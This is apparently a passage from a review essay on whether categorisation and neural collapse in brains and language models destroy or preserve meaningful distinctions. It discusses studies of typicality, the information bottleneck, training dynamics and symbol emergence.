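*Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation* (2026) argues that the brain compresses all of a person's experience of dogs into a single token small enough for working memory to handle. It calls this compression the "dimensionality collapse characteristic of symbolic representation".

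These views require less collapse than they may seem to. A system can give two inputs the same output while representing them differently internally. For example, people call both robins and penguins birds but can still tell them apart. In Harnad's example of colour perception, a given difference in wavelength is harder to detect within one colour than across a boundary between colours, but it doesn't disappear.

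Differences within a category also affect how people reason. Lupyan describes experiments in which people learned that robins have more potassium in their blood than humans do. They inferred that this was true of all birds more readily than people who had learned the same fact about penguins. A code that represented all birds identically could not produce this pattern.

### How much do language models compress?

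In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) argue that language models compress concepts too aggressively and lose semantic richness. They used 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture, from 1970s psychology experiments in which people rated how typical each item was of its category. They compared these ratings with the representations in more than 40 language models.

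The models' clusters matched the human categories fairly well, scoring about 0.55 at the best layer, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60 and did as well as models a hundred times its size. The models matched human ratings of typicality less well. Shani and colleagues measured how similar each item's vector was to that of its category name, such as robin to bird. In most models that generate text, this similarity correlated with the human ratings at less than 0.15, and the best result they highlight is 0.38, for BERT. The layers with the clearest categories did worse on typicality than the input layer.

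This fits the idea that representations lose detail as their categories get sharper. But a low correlation means only that typicality doesn't show up in one particular similarity. A probe might still recover it from the rest of the representation.

Their second result concerns efficiency. They scored each way of dividing the items X into clusters C by

$$\mathcal{L}= I(X;C)+\beta\cdot\big(\text{average squared distance from an item to its cluster's centre}\big)$$

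The first term is the number of bits that an item's cluster gives about which item it is, so it is lower for a few large clusters than for many small ones. The second measures how spread out each cluster is. With β set to 1, the models' clusters scored lower than the human categories at every number of clusters tried. Shani and colleagues conclude that models favour statistical compression, while humans keep "inefficient" concepts because they are more flexible.

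The design of the comparison favours the models. The clusters came from k-means, which searches for clusters with as little spread as possible, and spread is the second term of the score. Nobody chose the human categories to minimise distances between a model's vectors, so they would probably score worse even if the model's representations were as rich as a person's.

The formula also leaves out what the categories are for. It adapts the information bottleneck, a method that compresses X into Z while preserving information about a second variable Y:

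$$\min\; I(X;Z)-\beta\, I(Z;Y)$$

Shani and colleagues had no such Y, so they used the spread within clusters instead. But we can't say whether a category discards too much until we know what it is supposed to preserve. When researchers do specify a Y, human categories can look efficient. *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (2025) describes work by Zaslavsky and colleagues, who propose that colour vocabularies are close to the best possible trade-off between simplicity and how much a listener learns about the colour from a word. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) lists applications of the same method to grammatical person, tense, and words such as "this" and "that".

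### Structure inside the clusters

A network may also have lost less than it appears to. Yang and colleagues, who recovered ten classes of photographs from a network trained on five merged labels, also trained a network on 20 labels, made by randomly splitting each of the ten classes in two. In both experiments, the representations at one stage formed ten clusters that followed the images, and only later moved towards the five or 20 clusters that followed the labels. For a simplified network with one hidden layer, Yang and colleagues proved that training keeps different groups of inputs separable even when the groups share a label.

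The random split also shows that more distinctions don't necessarily mean more meaning. Twenty equally common clusters carry one more bit of information than ten, but here the extra bit is random.

For language models, Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, proves that training for next-word prediction cannot remove certain distinctions. Suppose a category contains only two words, cat and dog. Let h be the model's representation of a context, let q(h) be the probability of "cat" given that the next word is one of the two, and let $\bar q$ be the average of q(h). If the context gives I units of information about the choice, then the spread D of the representations around their mean satisfies

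$$D\;\ge\;\frac{16\,\bar q\,(1-\bar q)}{R^2}\,I$$

where R is an upper limit on the length of the difference between the two words' output vectors. The reasoning is short. If the context affects the choice, q(h) has to vary. It depends on h only through an inner product with that difference, so h has to vary too.

If "cat" and "dog" are equally likely in every context, I is 0 and all the contexts could share one point. If the context nearly always determines which of the two words comes next, I approaches 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) and D must be at least about 2.8/R². A model can therefore merge only contexts whose differences don't affect the next word.

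Abrahao proves this only for categories of two words and conjectures it for larger ones. The theorem also rules out only exact collapse, not near-collapse, because long output vectors make R large and can pick up very small differences. In tests on 286 word pairs from four models, the variance that the proof constrains always exceeded its lower limit, typically by a factor of about 21.

Abrahao also found that in 13 of 14 language models, differences between contexts with the same next word made up 79–91% of the variance, and differences between broad categories of words only 4–12%. This qualifies the finding of aggressive compression, although Shani and colleagues studied the vectors of words, while Abrahao studied the contexts that precede them. Words in a category were further apart when the choice between them depended more on context. But the total spread of a category showed no consistent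 relationship with context dependence, so the amount of variation alone is a poor guide to how many useful distinctions a model has kept.

### Does structure appear before collapse or after it?

Recent studies of training seem to support both the view that collapse destroys meaning and the view that it creates concepts. On the first view, one might expect meaningful structure to form early in training and be lost later, while on the second it should form only later.

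In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) ask why language models represent similar contexts similarly. This is puzzling because a long passage almost never occurs twice in training text, so nearly every context comes with a single next word. If these words are equally common, the theory of neural collapse predicts that a network will space them equally, whatever they mean.

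Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers on three artificial languages. In the simplest, each input names a shade of red or blue, a variety of one of four shapes, and a unique serial number. The label is the combination of colour and shape, such as "red circle". There are 800 inputs and eight labels, and the labels don't indicate that red circles have anything in common with red squares.

By epoch 30, the models nevertheless gave similar representations to inputs that shared a colour or a shape. By epoch 10,000, this pattern had weakened and the labels had moved towards equal spacing. Larger models showed both stages more clearly. The stages appeared in the same order in the other two languages, where the label depended on the subject and verb of a template sentence or on a word's place in a grammatical tree. In the tree language, the first, semantic stage came later, and a faint trace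 of it remained at the end of training.

Zhao and colleagues used RSA to compare each model with two ideal tables, one that counts the attributes two inputs share and one that records only whether their labels match. In the colour-and-shape language, these tables correlate with each other at 0.71, so a fully collapsed model would still score fairly high against the attribute table. They therefore repeated the analysis without pairs that share a label and still found the early structure.

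A much simpler model, which adds word vectors and scales the sum to length 1, went through the same two stages. Without the scaling, it ended in the semantic arrangement, so whether collapse follows depends on the model as well as the labels. Zhao and colleagues also caution that their models were trained on the same examples thousands of times, whereas language models are trained on most text only once.

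Abrahao found a different outcome in real language models, where semantic structure weakened after an early peak but did not disappear. In Pythia, a family of models with public checkpoints from throughout training, broad word categories accounted for about 3% of the variance at the start. Their share jumped between steps 32 and 64, peaked at 15–21% within the first thousand steps, and fell to about 6% by steps 4,000 to 32,000. In four of six model sizes, it then rose again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. OLMo-2, a model from another family, followed a similar course, but one Pythia model mostly declined after its peak. These findings conflict with Zhao and colleagues' results only if one assumes that real language models would behave like the artificial ones through the end of training.

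These early categories may reflect meaning only weakly. They partly follow parts of speech, and *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) finds that Pythia and OLMo3 models learn word forms and syntax before their semantic representations become stable. Shani and colleagues found that most of the match with human categories in another OLMo model developed during the first 100,000 training steps. Their first checkpoint was at step 1,000, so they couldn't have observed a jump as early as Pythia's.

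In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) reports the opposite order, with collapse first and abilities later. Billa trained transformers of six sizes on eight tasks, such as copying, sorting and multiplication, and tracked the effective rank of their last layer. The rank fell sharply in the first 200 to 1,000 steps and then recovered. The models learned addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication only after that, usually thousands of steps later. Probes could read parts of the correct answers before the models could produce them.

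Collapse comes before these abilities, but that order doesn't show that it helps produce them. The order is almost guaranteed, because rank always falls early and hard tasks always take longer to learn. Among the hard tasks, the depth of the fall didn't predict which one a model would learn first. The largest Pythia model tested succeeded at a logic task about 49,000 steps after its rank fell, so many other changes could have happened in between.

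The probes also had an easier task than the models, so their results are less striking than they appear. Just before the smallest model learned to copy five digits, it got no complete answers right, while a probe got 81% of individual characters right. If each of five characters had an independent 81% chance of being right, all five would be right only 35% of the time, so the difference in scoring explains part of the gap.

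Collapse didn't prevent learning either. The models learned easy tasks, such as comparing two numbers, while the rank was still falling.

### Different events with the same name

The two orders are compatible because the studies measure different things. In Pythia, Billa found the lowest effective rank between steps 32 and 256, which overlaps the period when Abrahao saw the category structure jump and peak. These may be two descriptions of one event. If a few broad categories come to account for most of the variation, effective rank falls and category structure becomes more prominent. Nobody has tested this by making both measurements on the same inputs.

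Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Invariance before structure*, use the word "compression" in a third way. They trained small networks, each with a fixed, random layer of 500 units and slightly different settings, to predict chaotic systems. They measured two kinds of compression. Parameter-space compression rises as the learned representation contains less information about which settings the network had. State-space compression rises as the representation predicts its own future better than the individual units do. Parameter-space compression reached half of its total change by about epoch 8, and state-space compression reached half of its eventual rise by about epoch 40.

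Neither measure tests whether the network has merged different inputs. The first compares networks only by how much information each representation carries about the true state of the system. If every network collapsed to a constant, this amount would be zero for all of them, and parameter-space compression would be perfect. The measure therefore can't detect collapse. The representations here became more informative during training, so we know that the networks did not all collapse to a constant.

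| Study | What collapses or compresses | When | Does the model lose distinctions between inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Inputs with one label merge, and labels become equally spaced | Late | Yes, but not those between labels |
| Billa | Variation concentrates in a few directions | Early, then partly reverses | Effective rank doesn't show this |
| Abrahao | Broad categories take a larger share of the variation | Early, then partly reverses | Not necessarily |
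| Rajpal and Goodman | The representation depends less on the network's settings | Early | Not necessarily |

### Coarse symbols and rich perception

Collective predictive coding, the hypothesis behind the captioning and emotion experiments described earlier, separates private representations from public symbols. *Symbol Emergence in Cognitive Developmental Systems* (2018), a survey, distinguishes the internal representations that each agent forms from its own experience from the symbol system that emerges when agents interact. The survey calls it naive to describe simple representation learning as symbol emergence. *On Parallelism in Music and Language* (2025) adds that internal representations are not yet symbols that an agent can use to communicate with others.

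According to the hypothesis, a shared symbol is the agents' joint inference about what they have each perceived. In the version used by Ochiai and colleagues, a caption c should have the probability

$$p(c\mid z_A,z_B)\;\propto\; p(z_B\mid c)\;p(c\mid z_A)$$

where $z_A$ and $z_B$ are the two agents' private visual representations. Neither agent can compute this alone. The speaker's proposal accounts for $p(c\mid z_A)$, and the listener's acceptance rule accounts for $p(z_B\mid c)$.

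On this view, symbols can be coarse without making perception coarse. The agents in the main captioning experiment used about 91 captions, so each caption could carry at most 6.5 bits on average, while telling 5,000 photographs apart takes 12.3 bits. Each agent's visual representation kept much more detail than the captions did. These agents' shared captions were about as visually specific as those of agents with identical vision models. With the most dissimilar pair of models, the coarser captions matched one agent's visual representations better than the other's.

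The experiment shows that a useful public code can be much poorer than the representations behind it, though not as poor as the three or four captions left in the collapsed controls. It can't show that rich perception survives communication, because the vision models were fixed throughout and could not have collapsed, whatever the agents exchanged.

The separation also explains why the data-processing inequality applies less often than it seems to. The inequality limits what a listener can learn from a symbol alone, but listeners usually have other evidence. Zhang and colleagues give the example that a person may experience the same fast heartbeat as anxiety in a stressful situation and as excitement in a thrilling one.

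### Asking which distinction has been lost

Much of the dispute disappears once we specify M. We can check this with the colour-and-shape language. The table shows how many bits of information about each distinction remain after different amounts of collapse, if all combinations are equally common.

| Distinction M | In the input | One point per label | One point per colour | A single point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
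| Red or blue | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Which of four shapes | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Which of three shades | 1.58 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Which of the 800 inputs | 9.64 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The second column of numbers describes the end state that Zhao and colleagues' theory predicts. Even complete neural collapse would preserve all information about colour and shape, because each label is a unique combination of the two. It would remove information about shades and serial numbers, which isn't needed to talk about red circles.

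The first position is therefore right that a code can't express a distinction it has lost entirely, but it would be wrong to conclude that a code which has lost many distinctions can't express the ones it has kept. The second position is right that a concept can do without most detail, but this doesn't justify losing whichever details a model happens to lose. Yang and colleagues' finding bears on the separate question of whether a distinction that seems lost really is.

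### What remains in dispute

One remaining disagreement is whether information about M is enough, or whether the representation must also be organised in the right way. Suppose we learn a rule from circles alone that classifies an input's colour by whether it is more similar to the red circle or the blue circle, and then apply it to a red star. If similarity depends on the number of shared attributes, as in the early stage of Zhao and colleagues' training, the red star has a similarity of 1 with the red circle and 0 with the blue one, so the rule works. After full neural collapse, the two similarities are equal, so the rule does no better than chance.

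The eight points still distinguish red from blue, but we would have to learn the colour of each combination separately. On Churchland's theory, a point's meaning depends on its position among other points, so this collapse would change what the representations mean. If clusters carry the content, as Shea argues, the representations could mean the same as before. The information is the same before and after the collapse, so measuring it can't settle the disagreement.

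People can also disagree about which distinctions belong to a concept. Shani and colleagues regard typicality as part of understanding what a bird is, and the robin and penguin experiment supports them for human concepts. Someone who only wants a model to sort birds from furniture might not care about typicality. Harnad points out that one object belongs to indefinitely many categories. A table is also a thing, a piece of furniture and perhaps an individual called Charlie, and the right category depends on the situation. It therefore makes sense for a system to keep more distinctions than any one concept needs if it has to serve purposes nobody has specified in advance.

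Finally, information about M may be necessary for meaning but not sufficient. Sand moves differently depending on the wind's direction, so its movement carries information about the wind. Harnad doesn't count this as categorisation, partly because the sand can't make a mistake, whereas a learner gets feedback from the world showing that some of its responses were wrong. On that account, a code could keep every distinction in its input and still have no meaning.
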